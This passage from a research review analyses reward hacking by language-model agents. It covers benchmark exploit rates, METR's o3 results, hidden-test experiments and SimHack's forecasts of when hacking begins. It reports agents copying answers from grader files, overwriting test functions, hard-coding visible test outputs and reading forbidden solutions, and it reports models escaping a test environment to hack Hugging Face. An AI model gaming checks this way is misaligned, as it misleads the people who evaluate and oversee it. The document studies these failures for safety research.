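The original study, *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), supports a narrower claim. Han and colleagues tested three of Perplexity's search agents. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, the agents found a copy of the question and answer on Hugging Face about 3.4% of the time. The 15% drop applies only to questions contaminated in this way. If it means 15 percentage points, it would lower the overall score by only about 0.5 points. Han and colleagues describe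 the overall drops from blocking Hugging Face as modest.

Turning off search had a much larger effect. One agent scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it, while its scores on GPQA, a set of science questions, hardly changed. Most of this difference need not be cheating, since looking things up is also a legitimate way to answer a question. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that search raised one agent's scores on six medical benchmarks by between 2 and 15 percentage points, but estimated the inflation from contamination at no more than 4%. In the crossing model, giving an agent internet access can therefore raise the reward for honest work as well as for exploits.

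NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found similar problems in its own tests. It gave coding agents internet access so they could install software packages. In 2 of 498 tasks, o3 used this access to read a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. GPT-5 solved three cybersecurity challenges by finding answers or walkthroughs online, and o3 solved one this way.

Successful cheating was rare in most of these tests. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports that agents cheated in at least 0.1% to 0.3% of runs on coding tasks and these cybersecurity challenges. The rate was 4.8% on another set of cybersecurity tasks, where agents crashed a server instead of using the intended vulnerability. Attempts were more common. Some agents edited the tests, for example, but the scoring system restored the originals before grading.

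CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it will now run coding tests entirely offline, but allow package installation and approved websites in cybersecurity tests. It had also found that other evaluators were running the same coding benchmark without internet access, so two published scores for the same model can differ because of permissions alone.

Access can matter independently of model scale, and not only for benchmark scores. For example, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

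### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. Each model could run shell commands and Python, and read and write files, but had no internet access. The four families of tasks were processing data, investigating server logs, speeding up programs, and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Each family had six steps, which a model could attempt separately or as a chain in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones.

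In one log task, the honest solution took about eight tool calls, but o3 finished in two by finding a file that the grader used and copying the answers from it. The answers were right, so the run counted as both a success and an exploit. The exploit rate in this benchmark therefore doesn't measure how far true reward falls.

The most common exploits were skipping or faking steps in a sequence (31%) and using leaked information (24%). Models also tampered with scoring code, exploited weak output checks, wrote solutions only for the visible tests, and disrupted the evaluation. Among models that showed their reasoning, 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient.

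The benchmark has a standard and a hard version of each step.

| Model | Success rate | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
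| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models had the same tools and permissions, so access alone cannot explain why some used exploits more often than others. Success rates do not explain it either, because Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often, but o3 used exploits in 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in none.

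Small differences in the table mean little. Each model attempted 10 instances per task family and 35 chains. Even if each instance counts as six steps, one exploit would be more than 1% of a family's sample. The paper's rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 in individual families therefore cannot be simple shares of that sample.

The most controlled comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. The 95% confidence interval for V3's exploit rate, 0.1% to 2.6%, is entirely below R1-Zero's, 10.0% to 18.5%. R1-Zero also had the higher rate in all four families, with rates ranging from 12.1% to 15.8%.

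But the models differ in more than the amount of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, while V3's post-training was mainly supervised fine-tuning. The difference in their results could therefore come from adding reinforcement learning, from leaving out fine-tuning that discourages shortcuts, or from both. Thaman treats the result as strong evidence of an association, not as a clean test of reinforcement learning.

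Models from other companies show a similar pattern. OpenAI's exploit rates rise from 0.9% for GPT-4o to between 6.8% and 11.8% for its four reasoning models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Anthropic comparison is weaker because Thaman treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the more reasoning-oriented model and compares it with the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose lower rate could reflect any improvement in Anthropic's training between the two.

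### How much each restriction helped

Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit, using four measures:

- Reduced file access removed files that could give away answers and limited which folders the model could see.
- Randomised outputs changed file names, or added a code that had to carry through from step to step.
- Hardened boundaries protected the scoring files and made the output checks stricter.
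- Step verification checked that the model had really done each step.

| Environment | Exploit rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% | None |
| Hardened boundaries | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Step verification | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Randomised outputs | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

Together, the measures cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Reduced file access and hardened boundaries, which restrict access most directly, had the largest individual effects. The other two measures mainly change what the grader checks, so permissions can't be credited with the whole reduction.

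The individual reductions add up to more than 100%, so the measures must overlap. If each removed its own percentage of the exploits the others left, the combined rate would be about 1.3%. The actual rate of 0.8% is somewhat lower, which suggests the measures complement each other.

The original rate of 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the standard exploit rates in the model table, so it probably covers a different mix of tasks. The reduction is an average across models, so it doesn't show whether the restrictions worked equally well on each one. It does show that the environment can change exploit rates about eightfold without any change to the models.

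### The jump at five tasks

Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, and then rose sharply at five, which Thaman calls a phase transition. The agent can check its own work through step 4, but in every family, step 5 is the first that the grader checks against data or criteria the agent cannot access. In the data family, for example, the agent must give a model's performance on hidden data at step 5.

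This differs from the phase transitions in the simulators, where the agent's network changed and the task stayed the same. Here the model is the same at every length, but the task gets longer and gains a hidden check at the same time. A longer chain offers more chances to cheat, but this alone should produce a gradual increase. If every step had a 1% chance of an exploit, the chance for the whole chain would be 3.9% at four steps and 4.9% at five. If step 5 had a 5% chance instead, the chance at five steps would be 8.7%. A hidden check could therefore produce a visible jump even if the model didn't change.

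Two other results fit this explanation less well. Step 6 also has a hidden check, so the rate should rise again at six steps, to 13.3% if that step also had a 5% chance, but exploit rates levelled off or fell slightly at lengths six and seven. The benchmark's chains of small, simple tasks, such as comparing version numbers, also showed a similar trend with length, even though they do not follow the same six-step plan. Their average exploit rate at length five was only 2.3%, however, compared with 8.1% in the main tasks.

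The jump may also be partly chance. Each of the 13 models attempted only five chains of each length, for a total of 65 chains of length five. An average of 8.1% corresponds to about five of those 65 chains containing an exploit, which is compatible with a true rate from roughly 3% to 17%.

An experimenter could test the explanation by keeping the chain at five steps and moving the hidden check to step 2 or step 4. If the jump moved with the check, the check would be the cause rather than the chain length. Either way, the jump would be a property of the task, though the model affects its size, since the exploit rates of reasoning models rose more steeply with chain length.

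### More exploits on harder tasks

The second apparent threshold is between the standard and hard versions. Hard versions have 2 to 10 times as much data, stricter checks, and less time and memory. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls on standard versions and 23 on hard ones. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models, including the two Claude models that had used no exploits on the standard versions. Thaman concludes that post-training suppresses reward hacking only up to some level of complexity.

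As with the long tasks in *SpecBench*, the crossing model can explain this by a lower reward for honest work, without a sudden change in the AI model. But the data cover only two difficulty levels, so they cannot show whether exploit rates rise steadily between them or jump at some point. The increase from 0.0% to 1.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also not statistically significant by itself.

It is also doubtful that the available exploits were the same in both versions. Thaman says they were, but the hard versions contained more decoys. In describing reduced file access, the paper lists decoys alongside cached answers as information the model should not use. More decoys could therefore give a model more opportunities to trigger the exploit detector, even if the model were no more inclined to cheat.

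Results from other benchmarks differ on whether models hack more when tasks are harder. Roth and colleagues also found more hacking on harder tasks. Half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, so many agents hacked without a long struggle first. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with models cheating more on impossible versions of easy tasks. This makes sense if difficulty affects honest work and exploits differently. Honest work can never pass the tests in *ImpossibleBench*, so extra difficulty only makes cheating harder, because the model may need to understand more of the code to cheat. In the other two benchmarks, the model can often take the same shortcut however hard the honest work is.

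The threshold may therefore appear to lie in the model or in the task, depending on which one the experimenter varies. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that models that solve more problems generally hack less, but cannot rule out that hacking has moved to harder tasks. If it has, testing several model sizes on one task could show hacking stopping at a certain size, while testing one model on several tasks could show it starting at a certain difficulty. Distinguishing a fixed threshold in the model from one that shifts with task difficulty would require testing several sizes from one model family at several levels of difficulty, with the same tools, permissions and exploits throughout.

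## Matching observation quality to what the model can see

File permissions determine what a coding agent can read as well as what it can change, so they also affect the last simulator setting, the quality of the agent's observations. Pan and colleagues varied this setting in the pandemic simulator by changing how much of the population was tested, and the true reward fell slightly as testing increased.

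A standard formula shows roughly how testing improves the agent's picture of infections. If a share q of the town is infected and n people take a perfectly accurate test at random, the estimate of q has a typical error of

√(q(1 − q)/n)

When q is 2%, the error is about 1.4 percentage points with 100 tests and 0.14 with 10,000. Each doubling of the number of tests reduces the error by about 29%, so an experimenter can gradually make the agent's observations more accurate by adding tests, without changing its actions or reward.

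### Three meanings of a better view

For a language model, a better view can mean more accurate information about the task, more context, or sight of the scoring itself.

| What improves | Example for a coding agent | Nearest equivalent in the pandemic simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of task information | A complete error log instead of a garbled one | More testing |
| Amount of context | A record of earlier attempts, or code by other agents | A longer history of test results |
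| Sight of the scoring | The tests, or the program that computes the score | Giving the policymaker the formula for its reward |

Only more accurate task information closely resembles the simulator's setting. Like testing, this information lets the model tell apart situations that would otherwise look alike.

Extra context can do this too, but it often includes examples of how to behave, which can make a model more likely to use an exploit. Showing a model how it is scored is a weaker match for the simulator's observation quality. The simulated policymaker never saw its reward formula and could not have read it, so it learned about the proxy only from the rewards it received. A language model can read a scoring program and notice a weakness before earning any reward.

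Most of the relevant experiments concern context and scoring. No published experiment seems to measure how the exploit rate changes as the task information is degraded step by step, for example by corrupting a growing share of an error log.

### METR's two task suites

The best-known evidence on visible scoring comes from METR's June 2025 report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. METR tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on two suites: HCAST, which consists mostly of software tasks, and RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering. The model used exploits in 0.7% of HCAST runs and about 30% of RE-Bench runs. On one RE-Bench task, it used them in every run.

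In the RE-Bench tasks, o3 could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to think of bypassing it. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and it wrote one that found the correct answer the scoring system had already computed.

METR offers two other explanations. The RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and the two suites use different scaffolding, which is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its turns. Both are plausible because other benchmarks have shown more cheating on harder tasks or with a fuller set of tools.

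The suites also award points differently. HCAST caps scores at 1, which an honest solution can earn, while on RE-Bench an exploit can score far above any honest solution. In the crossing model, these higher exploit scores widen the gap between the rewards for exploiting and for honest work, even if the AI model never sees the scoring function.

METR also looked for exploits differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, its staff inspected suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three task families where they had found cheating. On HCAST, another model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. When METR tried both the high-score check and the monitoring model on the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs, the two methods together found five exploits, and the monitor caught four of them. If the monitor also missed a fifth of the exploits on HCAST, the true rate there would be about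 0.9%, so missed cases probably explain little of the gap between the benchmarks.

A later independent replication attempt ran o3 ten times on a RE-Bench task where the goal is to speed up a fine-tuning script. A language model judge flagged all ten runs as reward hacking. Telling o3 not to copy the reference model made no difference, but warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to 3 in 10, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. These results support METR's finding that o3 hacks this task heavily. They don't support any explanation of the difference between the suites, because the replication attempt never hid the scoring and included no HCAST tasks.

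### Hiding the tests

Zhong and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of visibility with their impossible coding tasks, where the tests contradict the written specification. They made the tests read-only in one condition and hid them in another. The model can't edit the tests in either condition, so the only difference is whether it can see them.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. Unlike read-only access, it also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks.

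The near-zero rate is weak evidence about the models' inclination to cheat, because a model that cannot see that a test requires a wrong answer cannot write code to give that answer, however inclined it is to cheat. Most of the attempts that passed seem to have been solutions broad enough to pass unexpected tests. To measure inclination, researchers would need an exploit that works equally well whether or not the model can see the tests, such as ending the program early with a success code.

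An experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) helps explain why hiding tests harms honest work. Coding agents extended a program through a series of requests. The tests for the current request were always hidden, while those for earlier requests were either visible or hidden. Visible tests helped agents avoid breaking working features, and revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on. Hiding tests therefore changes the task information as well as the scoring.

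An agent that can see how it is scored may also find exploits it would otherwise miss. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told agents to cheat. On one task, agents that could read the scoring code found an exploit that agents without the code had missed in 49 attempts.

### Different exploit rates with the same view

Exploit rates vary widely even when every model can see the same answers. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 34 machine learning tasks and left the answers to a public evaluation set in the workspace. For up to 30 rounds, a simulated user kept asking for a higher score on that set. The models could exploit the answers by copying or training on them, but neither would help on a hidden private set.

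Models used exploits in 403 of 1,326 runs, or 30%. The rate was 97.1% for GPT-5.4 and zero for Llama 3.3 70B. Models that performed better on the private set tended to exploit more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. In further experiments, stronger pressure from the user made the first exploit come earlier, on average at round 4 instead of about round 20, and an explicit warning reduced the exploit rate from 100% to 8.3%.

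Roth and colleagues also kept what the models could see constant. They included a readable folder of solutions and tests in every task and varied what they wrote about it in the prompt. The table shows the share of tasks in which each model opened the forbidden files.

| Instruction in the prompt | gpt-5.6-sol | claude-opus-5 | kimi-k3 | glm-5.2 | gemini-3.1-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
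| Avoid unintended solutions | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid using a possible information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not access solutions or tests | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read this folder | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

For four of the models, the rate falls over several levels, but Gemini's drops abruptly when the prompt first names the forbidden files. In one run with only a general warning, Gemini reasoned that using the leaked solution was valid problem-solving. The more specific instruction rules out that interpretation.

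The drop does not establish a threshold, because the five instructions can be ordered but the distances between them can't be measured. The instructions also mix information about the leak with a ban on using it. An experimenter could separate the two by telling the model about the leak without forbidding its use.

Reading an available file is not always clearly cheating, either. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it, but the benchmark still counts this as a hack.

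### More context

The amount of context is easier to measure. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to hack its tests, then showed other models 3, 5 or 10 of the agent's passing programs from other tasks. The table shows what share of the other models' own programs were confirmed hacks.

| Model | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
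|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Hacking seems to increase gradually over this range. For Qwen3-235B, the log-odds of hacking rise by about 1.1 per doubling of the number of examples. At that pace, the hacking rate would take about four doublings to go from 10% to 90%.

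The range starts too high to show how hacking increases in Gemini, however. Examples from agents without the full training to hack produced almost no hacking in other models, so most of Gemini's increase probably comes between zero and three hacked examples. It could be steep or gradual. Either way, the examples teach an exploit and make it look normal, which is more like changing the starting policy than testing more people for an infection.

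A model's memory of its own actions can have a similar effect. In an experiment from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembered the earlier games, and could open a hidden file containing the solution. Three of the five models sometimes opened the file, often only after several games, and once a model had opened it, it almost always did so again.

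Each sequence of games therefore has an abrupt switch, but the average over many sequences can change gradually. For example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding the file in each game and always uses it afterwards. The model will have started hacking in 10% of sequences after one game, 41% after five and 65% after ten.

### Visibility in training and in use

A model still receives the reward when the scoring code is hidden during training, so it can learn an exploit that no prompt mentions, as with Prime Intellect's hidden words. One experiment trained Qwen3 4B on coding problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that ran its tests. The prompt named the function but did not mention the loophole. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. It discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and after training it hacked about 79%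 of the time.

METR points out that a finished model receives no reward during a test. The model can use an exploit only if something it sees suggests one or if it learned the habit in training.

The same difference in visibility can therefore have different consequences during training and in a finished model. Suppose o3's rates of 0.7% and 30% were the initial exploit rates in two training environments. If the log-odds of exploiting grow by a constant 0.2 per step, the made-up rate used earlier, the first environment is only about 21 steps behind the second, and both eventually approach 100%. In a finished model, the 43-fold difference would remain. During training, visibility may mainly affect when hacking starts, unless hiding the scoring makes the exploit so rare that no rollout ever uses it.

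Prohibitions also seem weaker during training than after it. Hu and colleagues trained four models for 500 steps with three exploits described in the prompt. Forbidding the exploits delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it, whereas most of the finished models that Roth and colleagues tested obeyed a specific ban almost completely. The models and exploits differ, but one would expect this pattern if reward strengthens a forbidden exploit whenever the model uses it. All four models also learned to hack when the prompt did not mention the exploits and they knew about them only from earlier documents.

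Training can also change how a model responds to information about the scoring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) changes what a model believes the grader rewards, then measures how much its behaviour shifts to match. When the grader's preference conflicted with the user's, the gap in favour of the grader rose from 29 to 83 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b after training that taught the model to hack. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 0 to 7 points.

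### Whether the model thinks it is in a test

Visible scoring code also suggests to a model that it is being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) formalises this problem with an agent that cannot directly observe whether it is in a test or in real use, but can infer this from everything it sees and act accordingly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a model's tasks are tests, and that scoring code is visible in 80% of tests and 10% of real jobs. A model that sees the code should put the probability of a test at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If no code is visible, it should put the probability at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. Showing the code could therefore change the model's behaviour even if the model never used it to find an exploit.

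The change could go either way. A model might behave better because it expects someone to check its work, or it might hack more because, as METR suggests, it may treat the tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome. When METR told o3 that a task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR cautions that the story was contrived enough that o3 could have seen through it. In the independent reproduction, o3 mentioned a scoreboard and an automatic grader. It also still hacked when the prompt was written like a casual request from a colleague.

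An experimenter could control for this by showing the model scoring code for its actual task in one condition and for an unrelated task in the other. Both conditions would look like tests, but only the first would help the model exploit its score.

### Only two points for visible scoring

The evidence on how seeing the scoring affects exploit rates compares only two conditions at a time, HCAST with RE-Bench or read-only tests with hidden tests. Two points cannot show whether the exploit rate changes gradually or in a step. The graded responses come from varying other settings, the wording of prompts and the number of examples. More accurate task information, the closest match to the pandemic simulator, has no exploit-rate curve.

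An experimenter could test more than two levels of visibility by showing a model 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or all 10 of a task's tests, but the grading rule would affect how the score rises with the number of visible tests. Suppose the model cannot solve the task and can only write in the answers it sees. If every test earns a point, each visible test adds one to its score. If the model must pass all ten to earn anything, its score stays at zero until all ten are visible, then jumps. Running both versions would show whether a jump came from the model or from the grading rule.

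## Predicting a larger run from smaller ones

Varying one setting shows how it affects the models in an experiment, but a developer usually wants to know how a larger model will behave before paying to train it. The strictest test of a correspondence is therefore to vary a setting in small runs, use the results to predict a larger run, and then train the larger model to check. This also tests for thresholds. Pan and colleagues warned that trends among small networks may not hold for larger ones, and a prediction error much larger than the usual variation between runs would support that warning.

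### A procedure

The experimenter varies one setting, such as model size or the number of rollouts per prompt, and keeps the rest of the training recipe fixed. The exploit should also stay fixed, and a program should be able to detect it.

The starting policy needs the most care because larger models usually know more when reinforcement learning begins. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) shows one way to control it, using worthless answers that a language model judge may accept, such as gibberish or "Thought process:". Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by these strings. They gave different groups of strings doses of 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.0%, and swapped the doses between seeds. Sampling 4,000 answers from the fine-tuned model, about 5% of what one training run generates, was enough to recover the order of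 the doses.

Each value of the setting needs several seeds. Using the same seed number for a small and a large model does not make them a matched pair, because their initial weights have no meaningful relation to each other (Zhao et al.).

Small models also need careful tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with randomly chosen combinations of settings such as learning rate. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best pretraining loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The results of poorly tuned small models could therefore be mistaken for an effect of size.

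The experimenter next fits a trend to the onset, the training step at which the exploit rate first passes a stated level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the median onset is step 160 at 0.5 billion parameters, 120 at 1 billion and 90 at 2 billion. Each doubling multiplies the onset by about 0.75, so the predicted onset at 8 billion is 90 × 0.75², or about step 51. The experimenter should record this prediction before training the larger model, with a range based on the variation between seeds. If five large runs reach onset between steps 45 and 60, the trend has held. If all five reach it by step 15, something changed between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the tests for a threshold can help show whether the change was a jump.

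Some runs may end before they reach the chosen level, so the experimenter knows only that their onset comes after the last step. If only half the seeds ever lead to hacking, the median is a poor summary, and the experimenter should also predict the share of runs that hack.

### How SimHack represents training

The closest existing test of this procedure is *SimHack*, which Deng, Bie and Ponomareva released in October 2026. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with one of two loopholes. In the "overwrite" version, the prompt names run_tests() as the function that will check the solution, and the model can supply its own version of it. In the "lazy" version, the prompt includes a few example tests, and the model can hard-code their answers.

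For each prompt, SimHack tracks the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack, or anything else, such as code that fails. It does not simulate the neural network. The starting probabilities come from sampling the target model before reinforcement learning. At each simulated step, SimHack draws a batch of rollouts from the current probabilities, following the recipe's prompt order and number of rollouts, and then updates the probabilities based on what it drew.

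Suppose a model's responses to a prompt are initially 20% correct answers, 1% hacks and 79% other, and that a batch of 16 rollouts contains three correct answers, one hack and 12 failures. Correct answers and hacks both get a reward of 3.5, while code that runs but fails gets 0.5. The average reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.3, so the three correct answers and the hack each get a GRPO score of (3.5 − 1.25)/1.3, or about 1.7.

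These scores change the log-odds of correct answers and hacks, both measured against the "other" class. Without a smoothing term that spreads updates over several steps, the rule is

Δ_new = Δ + η(A · Δ + b)

where Δ is the change in log-odds since training began and η follows the learning rate. The batch determines A, which strengthens or weakens earlier changes, and b, which adds a new push. If the batch raised both log-odds by 0.5, the prompt would move to about 29% correct and 1.5% hacks. Had only the hack's log-odds risen, hacks would have reached 1.6%, because correct answers would not have taken a larger share too.

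A hack on one prompt can also make hacks more likely on others. SimHack learns two short lists of numbers for each combination of prompt and behaviour, one describing the influence that combination has on others and one describing how it responds to influence. SimHack averages the outgoing influence of the correct answers and hacks in the batch, weighted by their scores, and applies the result to every prompt, including those outside the batch. The short lists need far fewer numbers than learning every pairwise effect separately, which would take almost 4 million for 992 prompts and two behaviours.

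The learned influences can also identify risky training data. One of the prompts with the strongest influence on hacking elsewhere was to count the ways to colour a grid. In the example rollout, the model returned memorised answers for three inputs and 0 for everything else.

### The main test

The full dataset contains 325 training runs under 33 settings, with more than 19 million rollouts. For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with one recipe. They then predicted when hacking would begin for eight recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model, defining onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. They simulated each recipe 100 times and compared the results with real runs they had not used to fit the simulator.

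The baseline used five real runs of each target recipe to predict the median onset of another five. The table gives the relative error of each method.

| Target recipe | Error of simulation | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
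| Easiest prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The simulation also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67 for the five real runs. The second random order best isolates the effect of size, because the ten small runs used the same recipe.

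Deng and colleagues assign the last training step as the onset for any run that never reaches 50%, so two sets of runs that both stay below that level get the same onset. This, rather than perfect prediction, probably explains the zeros in the table. Without the lower learning rate, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

The baseline is also at a disadvantage. Each recipe had ten real runs, repeatedly split into two groups of five, and the baseline predicts one group's onset from the other's. If the comparison used averages, the two groups would fall equally far on opposite sides of the ten-run mean, so that mean would have exactly half the baseline's error. This is only approximate for medians, but half of 26.9% is 13.4%, close to the simulation's 12.9%. The simulation therefore seems to be about as accurate as this test can measure. This is a strong result, but it does not mean that simulated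 runs are generally more informative than real ones.

Predictions of early onsets were less impressive. A developer who wants to stop before hacking takes over needs to know when the earliest fifth of runs will reach onset. The measure used for this penalises late predictions four times as heavily as early ones, and lower scores are better. The simulation scored 7.9% and the five real runs 8.3%. For the recipe with 32 rollouts per prompt, the simulation did much worse, scoring 14.4% against 3.8% for the real runs. If the error were consistent, a score of 14.4% would mean predicting onset either 18% too late or 72% too early, and the first seems more likely.

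The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49, so the method can save computation when a developer has many recipes to compare. But these figures exclude the computation used to measure the starting policy. To measure it this precisely, the researchers sampled 1,024 rollouts for each of the 992 prompts, or about a million in total. That is as many as about 20 training runs of the larger model, which generated about 49,000 each on average, although generating rollouts takes less computation than training on them.

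### Why the initial exploit rate is not enough

In some of these experiments, a policy with a higher initial exploit rate reached onset later than one with a lower rate. In Prime Intellect's experiments with planted words, by contrast, rarer words generally took longer to spread. The Prime Intellect experiments used one model, one prompt and one recipe. When recipes differ, other factors that affect growth can outweigh the initial rate.

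More rollouts per prompt could move the onset of hacking to an earlier step, as expected when hacks are rare at first. But reaching that step would not necessarily take less computation. With 16 prompts per step, for example, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt increases the batch from 256 to 1,024 rollouts. If this moved the onset from step 100 to step 60 (invented figures), hacking would take over after about 61,000 rollouts instead of 26,000.

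Hacking also began earlier when training started with easy prompts than with many other prompt orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard prompts are left for later, when few correct answers compete with hacks. They used the simulator to select four hand-designed orders, then trained real models with them. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four standard orders, and the rate of correct, honest solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The new orders didn't repair the loophole, so a long enough run could still lead to hacking.

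A forecast can also combine the initial rate with the reward that a behaviour earns. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a version of the growth law in which the growth rate depends on how many standard deviations a behaviour's reward is above that of the alternatives. The developers used measurements from before reinforcement learning, and one learning constant for the recipe, to predict whether various reward functions would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour. They used such predictions to design filters and reward changes against habits such as unnecessary formatting. The measurements came from the same model whose behaviour was being predicted, so these forecasts do not test transfer between model sizes.

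### What the transfer leaves untested

The two Qwen3 models differ in size by a factor of about seven, or 2.7 doublings. Going from 4 billion parameters to a trillion would take another eight doublings. Lourie and colleagues found that trends in pretraining loss extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude, after which small sampling errors grew into large ones. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports reliable predictions over up to two orders of magnitude of compute for game-playing agents, but only after replacing the average return, which changed unevenly, with an Elo rating. Both results concern performance, so they offer little guidance on how far one can extrapolate an exploit rate.

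The prediction also uses data from the larger model, which SimHack samples before training to measure how often it hacks on each prompt. The prediction's success suggests that, over this range, model size affects when hacking begins mainly through the starting policy, and that the rules for how behaviour changes carry over fairly well from smaller models to larger ones. Predicting hacking in a model that does not exist yet would also require predicting its starting policy, which is a harder problem.

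The small and large models trained on the same pool of prompts with the same loophole. The influences between prompts are specific to that pool, so the fitted simulator cannot predict what would happen on a new set of tasks. The runs also differed from frontier training in using low-rank adapters and short, single answers instead of long tasks with tools.

The 50% marker is one choice of threshold, and it measures behaviour, not the true reward. In the overwrite environment, a correct solution still counts as a hack if it comes with a harmful test function, so the hack rate can reach 50% without the true reward falling. Other studies define onset differently. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tries 12 pairs of thresholds for the reward gap and the shortcut behaviour, and uses the most common onset step. If the log-odds grow by 0.2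 per step, an exploit passes 5% about 15 steps before it passes 50%, so a developer who wants to stop at 5% should predict that point directly.

Most importantly, no new exploit appeared only in the larger model. If the initial sample contains no hacks on a prompt, the program replaces the zero with a small positive number. The predicted onset of an exploit that nobody has observed would then depend partly on that arbitrary number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a possible approach in which models are fine-tuned on a task to observe how much earlier the ability emerges as the amount of data increases. The resulting "emergence law" could help estimate the model size at which an ability would appear without fine-tuning. This would work for an exploit only if someone had already thought of it and could write examples of it.

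### A warning from the model's view of its grader

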